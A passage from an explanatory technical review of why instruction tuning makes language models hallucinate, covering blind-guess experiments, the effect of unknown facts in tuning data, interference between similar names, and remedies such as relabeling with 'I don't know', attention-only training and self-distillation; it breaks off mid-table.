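This is lowest at $p = 0.05$, the writer's own rate of abstaining. On the 40 questions it can't answer, the model will abstain about twice and invent a year 38 times. It will also withhold about three of the 60 years it knows.

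Now suppose the model can tell which years it knows, so it can use a different abstention rate for those it doesn't. The writer answered all 60 questions whose years the model knows, so the best rate there is zero. The writer abstained on five of the other 40, so the best rate there is 12.5%, and the model still invents a year for 35 of them. That is only three fewer than before, because the model is trained to match a writer who answered most of these questions. If it abstained with 99% probability on each of the 40 instead, its loss on the choice between answering and abstaining would rise from about 15 to about 161.

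The result changes if the developer replaces the responses to the model's 40 unknown questions with "I don't know".

| Training responses | Can the model tell which years it knows? | Years invented, out of 40 | Known years withheld, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's own | no | 38 | 3 |
| The writer's own | yes | 35 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for all 40 | no | 24 | 24 |
| "I don't know" for all 40 | yes | 0 | 0 |

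These are averages for a model that picks its opening at random according to the probabilities. If the model always took the more probable opening, it would answer every question in the first three cases, because "I don't know" has a probability below one half in each.

In the worst version of the reverse case, the writer's five gaps would all be among the 60 years that the model knew. A model that could tell known years from unknown ones would then learn to withhold five years it knew and invent all 40 that it didn't.

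So a model needs some signal of what it doesn't know, and training responses that match that signal, to abstain when it should. Ordinary tuning data doesn't provide such responses, even if the model can detect its own ignorance.

### Is there a usable signal?

Schulman thought that models have the information they need to express their uncertainty. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Talk RL, he said that their next-token predictions are generally well calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Training on next-token loss directly encourages this calibration. He inferred that getting a model to express its uncertainty about as well as a person does shouldn't be insurmountable, though he expected models to struggle with questions at the edge of their knowledge.

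A model can be uncertain about the next word without being uncertain about the fact, but some evidence suggests that its uncertainty extends to facts. Zucchet and colleagues' small model was less confident about people absent from its training data than about people included in it. Models' internal states also carry some information about which answers are correct.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) tested whether tuning destroys the signal, using models that had become more prone to fabricate answers after tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It concludes that models largely keep their awareness of what they don't know but lose the ability to express it, so restoring honesty may not need extensive retraining. However, the main test used questions with false premises, which a model might reject for reasons other than recognizing a gap in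 its knowledge.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

The averaging formula has a close parallel in on-policy self-distillation, a recent way of training models to reason. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given extra material, such as a reference solution. Another copy, the student, attempts the problem without that material, and training pushes its predictions toward the teacher's. Researchers can control exactly what information the teacher has that the student doesn't.

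*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the teacher's advantage in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong, the student recovered a correct answer 37% of the time and the teacher 77%. The teacher did no better than the student with an empty reference and slightly worse with an unrelated one, so its advantage came from the content of the reference solution.

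The paper also proves that the student can't fully match such a teacher. Under forward KL divergence, a loss that penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, the student does best by matching the average of the teacher's predictions over the possible references. This should make the student less certain where the teacher's advantage is large.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that the student becomes overconfident. This is partly because it analyzes a different loss, reverse KL divergence, which penalizes the student for writing things the teacher finds unlikely and so pushes it to concentrate on the teacher's most confident choices. The student learns to sound as confident as the teacher, which the paper calls the "voice of a winner", without the information that justified that confidence.

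Instruction tuning on written responses uses a loss of the forward kind, so one would expect a tuned model to spread its probability over several towns or years while keeping the wording of a writer who knew the answer. That would fit both Schulman's point about calibrated tokens and the complaint that tuned models sound sure of everything. This is only an analogy, because both papers deal mainly with reasoning problems and not with stored facts.

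### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the habit of guessing carries over to new questions. If tuning teaches a model how to respond to questions it can't answer, then changing the responses to such questions in the training data should change how the model responds to new ones.

Their explanation begins with which lessons are easy to learn. On a familiar question, the base model already has a useful link between the question and the answer, and tuning can build on it. On an unfamiliar one it has no such link, but it can still reduce the loss by learning which responses are common among unfamiliar examples. The researchers call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

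$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and $s_i$ is the written answer or the reward for example $i$. The distribution $P$ is the same for every question, and in supervised tuning it matches how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model learns $P$ during tuning and guesses from it when a new question is unfamiliar.

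They tested this with Llama 2 7B, first on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model, after a few worked examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were familiar and half were unfamiliar. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the correct letters for familiar examples were still spread evenly, but those for unfamiliar examples were half B and half C.

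On the skewed set, a model that doesn't know the answer can lower its average loss from $\log 4$ (about 1.39) to $\log 2$ (about 0.69) by splitting its probability evenly between B and C instead of among all four letters. On new questions, both tuned models favored the correct letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model tuned on the skewed set approached half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D, while the other model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters.

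The model learned to choose B or C when unsure, though no one would write such a rule. It did this mainly on questions where it lacked the answer, so it must have some signal that a question is unfamiliar. A low probability on the correct letter can also mean that a question needs difficult reasoning, so this experiment concerns hard questions in general as well as missing facts.

The other experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and is closer to the example with the churches. The base model answered each question 12 times, and a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. This is a far stricter standard than SliCK's. Kang and colleagues then compared three versions of the training data.

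| Responses in training | What the tuned model did as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" responses, placed regardless of familiarity | Said "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

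The last two versions are the most informative comparison. Both started from the same base model and contained the same number of "I don't know" responses, so the model had the same signal available in each. It used the signal only when the training responses followed it. The paper reports these results as trends, without exact rates.

### Rewards and graders

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which the reward determines the best blind guess. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward for giving it is

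$$2q - 3(1 - q) = 5q - 3$$

In one version, the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, so answering was better whenever there was any chance of being right. In the other, it lost nothing for abstaining, so abstaining was better whenever $q$ was below 0.6. A random choice among four letters would earn −1.75 points on average. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward guessed more often, while the model trained with the second abstained more often. Goldberg had pointed out that a model can't be rewarded for saying "I don't know" if it never says it. Both models avoided this problem because their earlier supervised tuning included abstentions.

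The third setting was reward models, which grade another model's responses, in this case by predicting whether an answer was correct. The reward model tended to approve unfamiliar answers to new questions, right or wrong, if every unfamiliar example in its training data contained a correct answer, and to reject them if every such example contained a wrong one.

To train Llama 2 7B to write one-sentence biographies and summaries of books and films, the researchers built two graders from the same base model. One learned from 10,000 graded responses by GPT-3.5, a larger and better-informed OpenAI model, and the other from 10,000 graded responses by Llama 2 7B itself. GPT-3.5's responses included correct facts that the grader could not check, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly. Llama's responses on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, and the grader that learned from them gave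 unfamiliar claims lower scores.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader trained on Llama's own responses | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious grader produced at least as many true statements as the model trained only with supervised tuning, and far fewer false ones.

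The supervised model behaved much as the imitation argument predicts. Its training responses were opening sentences from Wikipedia, and on unfamiliar subjects it gave about as much detail as on familiar ones, but more of it was wrong. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, it described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious grader wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

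### How far the results carry

The experiments are good evidence for the central claim that a model's default response to unfamiliar questions depends on the responses it was trained to give to such questions, but weaker evidence about general assistants. Kang and colleagues used one seven-billion-parameter base model and trained it for one task at a time. They deliberately drew the test questions from the same source as the training questions, so a model that learned to say "I don't know" to trivia might still invent a biography. They list partly familiar questions and general-purpose tuning as open problems.

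Pletenev and colleagues' adapters provide some evidence of wider carry-over. After training on a handful of facts, they stopped declining to answer questions, even though almost none of the questions were in the training data. But these questions all came from one database, so they were still similar in form.

Later work has mostly built on Kang and colleagues' finding rather than repeating their tests. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how well a model knows each fact, then uses the estimate to weight training examples and to teach the model to say "I don't know". This kept accuracy close to that of standard tuning and improved how the model expressed uncertainty about unknown facts. These results fit the blind-guess account, but they again come from questions like those in training.

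Kaplan and colleagues considered the imitation argument as an explanation for errors on known facts, but found that interference between similar names fit their data better. Their study did not cover errors on unknown facts, so the argument may still be right about those.

Kang and colleagues' experiments also don't test training on familiar questions alone, because every version of their TriviaQA data included unfamiliar ones. That comparison matters for choosing training data. In the example with the churches, removing the 40 unknown questions would leave 60 questions that all have answers. A model that couldn't tell which years it knew would then learn never to abstain, and would invent all 40 missing years. Even if it could tell, it would have no training examples of what to do when it didn't know.

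## What controlled experiments show about training on unknown facts

Training on unknown facts makes a model worse at questions it could answer before, but mostly after it has learned the unknown facts. The most detailed evidence comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who varied the share of unknown facts in a tuning set of fixed size. They also trained models on known facts alone for comparison, which Kang and colleagues did not do.

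### Varying the share of unknown facts

The questions covered 12 kinds of fact from EntityQuestions, including birthplaces, spouses, record labels and capitals. After sorting the facts with SliCK, the researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions in which the unknown share ranged from 0% to 100%. Within each set, every kind of question had the same share of unknown facts, so the mix of kinds stayed the same as the unknown share changed. The researchers also removed overlaps between training and test questions, so a model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

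In a training set of fixed size, every added unknown fact replaces a known one. A fall in accuracy could therefore mean that unknown facts are harmful, or only that the model had fewer known facts to train on. To separate these explanations, Gekhman and colleagues trained a second model on only the known facts in each mixed set. For a set with 25% unknown facts, they trained the second model on the other 75%.

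They trained PaLM 2-S for 50 passes over the data, updating all of its weights, and compared the model at two points in each run. The first was the pass with the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Ending training there is called early stopping. The second was the end of the run, when the model reproduced every training answer.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

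With early stopping, a model trained on both known and unknown examples scored almost the same as one trained on only the known examples. When training stopped, the model had learned most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, so the unknown examples mainly took the place of known ones that could have been used instead.

After 50 passes, the models trained on mixed sets did clearly worse than those trained on only the known examples from those sets, and the difference grew with the share of unknown examples. The extra passes barely hurt the models trained on known facts. Long training alone therefore does not explain the damage, which also required the model to learn the unknown examples.

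Early stopping is harder to use as a remedy outside an experiment. A general tuning set mixes many tasks, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that each may have a different best stopping point. The best number of passes can also differ between training setups. When Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with a higher learning rate, accuracy peaked within one or two passes and then fell by about 15 points.

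### A straight line through the results

After each pass of each run, Gekhman and colleagues recorded the test accuracy and counted how many known and unknown training answers the model had learned. A linear regression on these records gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is in percent, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$ terms count the learned examples of each kind. If a model learns another 614 unknown facts, which is 10% of the training set, the predicted accuracy falls by 0.83 points, or about 87 of the 10,481 test questions.

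Suppose a model has learned everything in a set that is half known and half unknown. The formula predicts

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

For the mixed set, the measured accuracy was 38.8%, higher than the formula predicts. For a fully learned set with only unknown facts, the formula predicts 28.6%, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%. These results suggest that accuracy falls faster as the share of known examples shrinks, though two points are too few to establish a curve.

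The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$), but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Many of the data points come from successive passes of the same run, so they are not independent. Within a run, the number of unknown facts learned also rises with training time, and a regression can't fully separate their effects. The comparison with models trained on only the known facts is better evidence that the unknown facts were responsible.

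The formula also doesn't apply to other datasets. It uses only proportions, so it would predict the same loss from 60 unknown facts in a set of 600 as from 600 in a set of 6,000. Pletenev and colleagues found no such regular pattern with their small adapters. The share of their questions that moved to a worse knowledge category was 5.3% after training on one unknown fact, 24.5% after ten, and 14.8% after 50. With so few examples, the particular answers in the set probably matter more than their number.

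### Kinds of question not in the training data

Gekhman and colleagues also set aside seven kinds of question that appeared nowhere in training, such as who founded a company or who wrote a book. They excluded kinds that were too close to the training questions, such as places of death, because the training data included birthplaces.

Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these questions too, but by less. The largest drop was about 6 points, against about 14 on the original 12 kinds. The corresponding regression was

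$$\text{accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 3.0\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Training on the locations of obscure places can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns to answer without a basis in its knowledge, as the imitation argument predicts. But the training could also damage stored facts that the model needs for other kinds of questions, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

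### Which known facts help most

To test whether it is safest to train only on facts that the model always gets right, Gekhman and colleagues trained models on each SliCK category separately and on the natural mix. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and after 50 passes, with a column for each category of test question.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
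|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

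The row for unknown facts shows the clearest damage. After 50 passes, the model trained on unknown facts gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. A model trained for just as long on HighlyKnown facts missed fewer than 2% of those questions.

Training on HighlyKnown facts was safe but not the most useful. Training instead on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model gets right with some prompts and not others, raised accuracy on similar test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on other questions. Training on facts the model recalls less reliably apparently helps it produce them. The natural mix did equally well with early stopping, so a training set doesn't have to consist entirely of MaybeKnown facts, but the mix lost more accuracy with longer training.

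The HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown training sets had the same size and format, and neither contained unknown facts, yet the model tuned on one scored three percentage points higher on the test questions than the model tuned on the other. This difference complicates the idea that tuning only teaches format.

Fifty passes over WeaklyKnown facts cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 73.5%, which was roughly half the damage done by unknown facts. In contrast, further training on rarely seen people did little harm to Zucchet and colleagues' small model. Some facts are labeled WeaklyKnown because of lucky guesses, so the set probably contained facts that were effectively new to the model.

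### Training in two stages

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) built on the MaybeKnown result. They sorted 169,164 question-answer pairs with SliCK and trained Qwen2-7B on the 36,897 that were MaybeKnown. Then they sorted all the pairs again, because some facts outside the training set had become easier for the model to produce. In a second stage, they trained the model on all the pairs that were now MaybeKnown, mixing in a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts on each pass to limit forgetting.

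The abstract reports that this increased the knowledge acquired "in this stage by 24%". The number of HighlyKnown facts in the training data rose from 34,426 to 49,959 in the first stage and to 53,691 in the second. The second gain is 24% of the first but increases the total by only 7.5%. The second stage added very little on test questions.

| Model | Before tuning | After one stage | After two stages |
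|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 29.93% | 32.98% | 33.80% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 31.55% | 39.16% | 39.59% |

A third round brought no further improvement for Qwen2-7B.

Training on some facts may help a model produce others. After the first stage, 6,821 WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts that were not in the training set had become MaybeKnown. Most of these changes could be noise, because the prompts and sampled answers vary between tests. When Li and colleagues retested an untuned model, about 5,300 facts changed in the same way. But another 3,618 facts became HighlyKnown after tuning, and none did in the retest. Most of these 3,618 facts had been WeaklyKnown, which suggests that tuning made stored facts easier to recall and taught few new ones.

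Training on MaybeKnown facts also did some harm in this study. After this training, Qwen2-7B never gave the correct answer as its most probable one for 9% of the facts it had known best. For LLaMA3-8B, the figure was only 1%.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

A developer can also keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with the training set in which half the questions were unknown. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

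That accuracy is not directly comparable with the ordinary model's 43.0%, because the ordinary model answered every question. Of all test questions, the new model answered about 36% correctly ($0.618 \times 0.587$) and about 22% incorrectly.

| Training answers for unknown questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
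| The real answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, training on the relabeled data reduced correct answers by about 7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 35. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the ordinary model would score −14 per 100 questions and the model trained on relabeled data would score +14. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer the ordinary model.

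Only 33% of the test questions were Unknown under SliCK, so at least 8% of all test questions were ones the relabeled model knew the answer to but declined. Many of these may have been WeaklyKnown questions, which the tuned models usually got wrong anyway.

Long training did less damage with the relabeled data. Accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes. But the model answered fewer questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell by about two points, compared with four for the ordinary model.

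### What test accuracy leaves out

The relabeling experiment is also the only part of the study that provides much evidence about errors on unknown facts. Elsewhere, Gekhman and colleagues used test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, but test accuracy mostly reflects errors on known facts. Even the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got 99% of the Unknown questions wrong, because its training data contained no examples of declining to answer.

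The study used one base model, partly because sorting the questions took more than 15 million model runs. All the answers were short, and the training data contained no other tasks, such as summarizing or writing advice. Becker and colleagues cite other studies that found the effect in long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

### Correct answers that do worse than wrong ones

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, found a similar effect in a very different test. They tested Mistral 7B and three sizes of LLaMA-2 on multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. Each model first answered the questions after seeing a few worked examples, and the researchers used its answers to build three training sets of equal size.

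| Training set | Questions | Answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | Those the base model got right | Correct |
| Incompatible | Those the base model got wrong | Correct |
| Self-aligning | The same ones it got wrong | The base model's own wrong answers |

They added an equal amount of general instruction data to each set and trained for three passes. Models trained on the harmonious set scored higher than those trained on the incompatible set in all 48 comparisons of model, subject and test. The average difference was 11 points on held-out questions from the same source and nearly 15 on MMLU questions, whether or not those questions covered the field used in training.

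More surprisingly, the self-aligning set also beat the incompatible one in 45 of the 48 comparisons, by 5 to 10 points on average, even though all its answers to domain questions were wrong. Both sets had the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the result. For three of the models, the researchers also tested adding the necessary facts to the prompts in the incompatible set. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 42.8%, as one would expect if having to learn the answers had lowered it.

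The multiple-choice format allows another explanation, however. In the incompatible set, the option that the base model preferred was always wrong, so a model could lower its loss by learning to avoid the option it would otherwise choose. That would reduce its accuracy on every subject, which would fit the finding that scores fell as much in unrelated fields as in related ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the effect on new kinds of question was less than half as large as on the kinds used in training. After training on incompatible history questions, Mistral scored 29% on related MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Three passes over the training data seem unlikely to have erased that much knowledge of history.

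When Ren and colleagues mixed the self-aligning and incompatible sets in different proportions, some mixture usually did better than either set alone, so perfect agreement with the base model wasn't generally best here either. They argue that tuning works best when it leaves the model's ranking of possible answers unchanged. Across 96 tuned models, those that kept more of the original ranking tended to score higher, though for LLaMA-2-7B the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

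### Where the unknown facts are concentrated

Gekhman and colleagues spread unknown facts evenly across all question types. Real data are less even, because a base model may have learned nearly every country in a set but few of the birthplaces. Dang, Hu and colleagues (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025) tested what happens when all the unknown facts belong to one question type.

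Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, and reserved half of these known people for testing. They then trained one copy of the model on questions about known people only. In four variants, all the questions of one kind, such as those about birth years, were about unknown people instead.

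After three passes, accuracy on the affected kind of question had fallen by more than half. On birth-year questions, it was 25%, compared with 55% for the model trained on known people. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points on average on the other three kinds of question, and by 3.5 points on a separate set of real-world questions.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one kind of question. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly at first and fell sharply only when most of the facts were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues' results deviate from their own line in the same direction. When Dang and colleagues removed the known examples of that kind, accuracy dropped steeply even with a few unknown ones. Part of that drop could reflect a lack of practice, since the model saw few questions of that kind. They found the same pattern with real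 facts from EntityQuestions.

The overall share of unknown facts may therefore predict the risk poorly. A tuning set could contain 95% known facts and still do considerable harm if the other 5% included all of its questions about birthplaces.

The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained a model on examples in which all four kinds of fact were unknown, except for the final 20%, which were known. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the known examples into the rest. The known examples were about different people from the test questions, so the model can't have relearned the test facts from them. It had probably kept most of those facts but temporarily become worse at producing them.

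### Ordinary instruction data

These experiments use dense sets of factual questions, but ordinary instruction data may do less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model. Alpaca's responses come from a larger model and contain facts only incidentally. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) found that training on larger models' outputs led to more wrong answers on questions the tuned models had not seen.

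## Why learning new facts damages old ones

A model that learns new facts can start to give wrong answers about Milan even if none of those facts mentions Milan. The best-supported explanation is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so training that changes its answer for one name also shifts its answers for similar names. Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with two alternatives.

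| Explanation | Why the old facts suffer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Every training example contains an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows | Unknown facts do similar damage whatever the names in them look like |
| Limited capacity | New facts take up space that old facts occupied | Damage grows with the number of new facts and affects old facts of all kinds |
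| Interference | New facts change weights that similar old facts depend on | Damage grows with the similarity between new and old names |

The habit explanation applies the imitation argument to facts the model knows. More than one explanation could be true.

### The damage in newer models

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the damage with four kinds of question from EntityQuestions, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is in. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds.

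Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93% on these held-out facts within two passes, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. A control model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%. The larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended at 85–86%, 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less firmly. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from 64% to 43%. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, training only on HighlyKnown facts did more damage than training on the mixed set. It cut accuracy from about 16% to below 5%, while the mixed set left it at about 14%. A tuning set without unknown facts can therefore still make a model worse at recalling facts it barely knows.

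### City-like names and random identifiers

To distinguish between the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the small Qwen model which country each one was in. Some names, such as "Bergadena", combined pieces of real place names (Bergamo and Pasadena). Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, the countries and the training method were the same for both.

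The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case. Learning a million places with city-like names lowered its score on held-out facts about real places by 39 points. With random identifiers instead, the score fell by between 0 and 4 points at every size. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random codes barely changed the damage.

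The researchers then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. For each type, they trained the model on 10,000 facts.

| New names | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
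| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the model's internal representations of two names. It is 1 when the representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The measurements come from the base model, so tuning cannot have created the pattern.

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the explanation, because a million identifiers need at least as much storage as a million city-like names. The model was also probably far below its limit. At 32 bits for an identifier and about 8 for a country, a million facts take about 40 million bits, while Allen-Zhu and Li's higher estimate implies that this model could store 3 billion bits.

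A general habit of answering can't explain the difference either, since every training example contained an answer in both conditions. A narrower habit might explain it, if the model learned to guess when a name looks like a city and treated identifiers as a separate category. This habit would also affect names more strongly the more they resembled those in the training examples.

Measurements inside the model fit interference better, though they don't rule out a narrower habit. In the first pass, the representations of held-out places moved by about 5%, whether the model was learning identifiers or city-like names. After that, they stopped moving if the new names were identifiers, but continued to about 11% if the names were city-like.

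### How an update reaches a similar name

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simplified model of storage called an associative memory. It represents each name $x$ by a vector $k_x$, the key, and each possible answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$. A single matrix stores all the facts:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the memory gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest:

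$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Suppose training now adds a fact with name $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. The memory converts its scores for $x_j$ into probabilities $p_y$. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to each score is $p_y - 1$ for the correct answer and $p_y$ for every other answer. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u})\,k_{x_j}^\top, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y\, u_y$$

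This raises the score of the new answer and lowers the scores of the answers that the memory had preferred. The effect on an old fact about another name $x_h$ follows from multiplying the change by the key for that name:

$$u_y^\top \Delta W\, k_{x_h} = \eta\; u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}) \times k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the new fact has no effect on the old one.

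For example, suppose a memory has two possible answers, Italy $(1, 0)$ and Greece $(0, 1)$, and has stored only Milan's country. Milan's key is $(1, 0)$ and Bergadena's is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so they overlap by 0.8. Before training on Bergadena, the memory gives it a score of 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, or probabilities of 69% and 31%. A training step towards Greece with $\eta = 1$ raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.69 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount. Milan's scores move in the same directions, by 0.8 times as much.

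| Name and stage | Score for Italy | Score for Greece | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena, before the step | 0.80 | 0.00 | Italy |
| Bergadena, after the step | 0.11 | 0.69 | Greece |
| Milan, before the step | 1.00 | 0.00 | Italy |
| Milan, after the step on Bergadena | 0.45 | 0.55 | Greece |
| Milan, after a step on an identifier with overlap 0.1 instead | 0.95 | 0.05 | Italy |

In both cases the memory learns the new fact, but only the one about Bergadena makes it place Milan in Greece.

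With many new facts, the pushes on Milan partly cancel, but their typical combined size still grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the old fact is safer when this ratio is larger:

$$R_h = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; m_h}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j \left(k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors and $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest competitor before tuning. A smaller lead makes forgetting more likely, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

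The researchers use this formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and with the similarities they measured, those predictions are sometimes wrong. Random identifiers have an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them give $S_h$ a value of roughly 200,000, while ten thousand city-like names give at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but the model lost about 4 points with them, against 10.3 with the city-like names. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is similarity that any two names share and that causes no interference.

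The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but in the experiments the representations of held-out places move. The derivation gives a plausible reason why overlap matters, but the experiments with invented names are stronger evidence.

### Training only the attention layers

If the damage comes from learning new facts, one remedy is to prevent the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only some of the weights. They compared the attention layers with the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

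| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With only its attention layers trained, the model learned to answer in the required form but learned almost none of the new facts. Results for smaller groups of weights confirm that the method works because the model learns so few new facts. Training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 9% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 92%, while training another part taught it 24% and left accuracy at 88%.

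According to an appendix to the paper, preventing forgetting requires training only one component of the attention weights, not all of them. But in the paper's tables for the small Qwen model, training all the attention weights worked slightly better than training any single component.

### Self-distillation

Developers who want the model to learn the new facts need another method. Self-distillation trains on them as usual but penalizes the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy as the teacher, and then trained on the mixed set with the loss

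$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the written answers. $L_{\text{distill}}$ is the KL divergence from the teacher's next-token probabilities to those of the model being trained, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This teacher has no extra information, unlike the teachers in on-policy self-distillation.

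Suppose the teacher's guesses for Bergadena's country are Italy 50%, Spain 30% and Greece 20%, while the training answer is Greece. The ordinary loss keeps pushing Greece towards 100%. If $\lambda = 1$ and the penalty compares the probabilities directly, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the training answer:

| | Italy | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
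| Teacher | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Training answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
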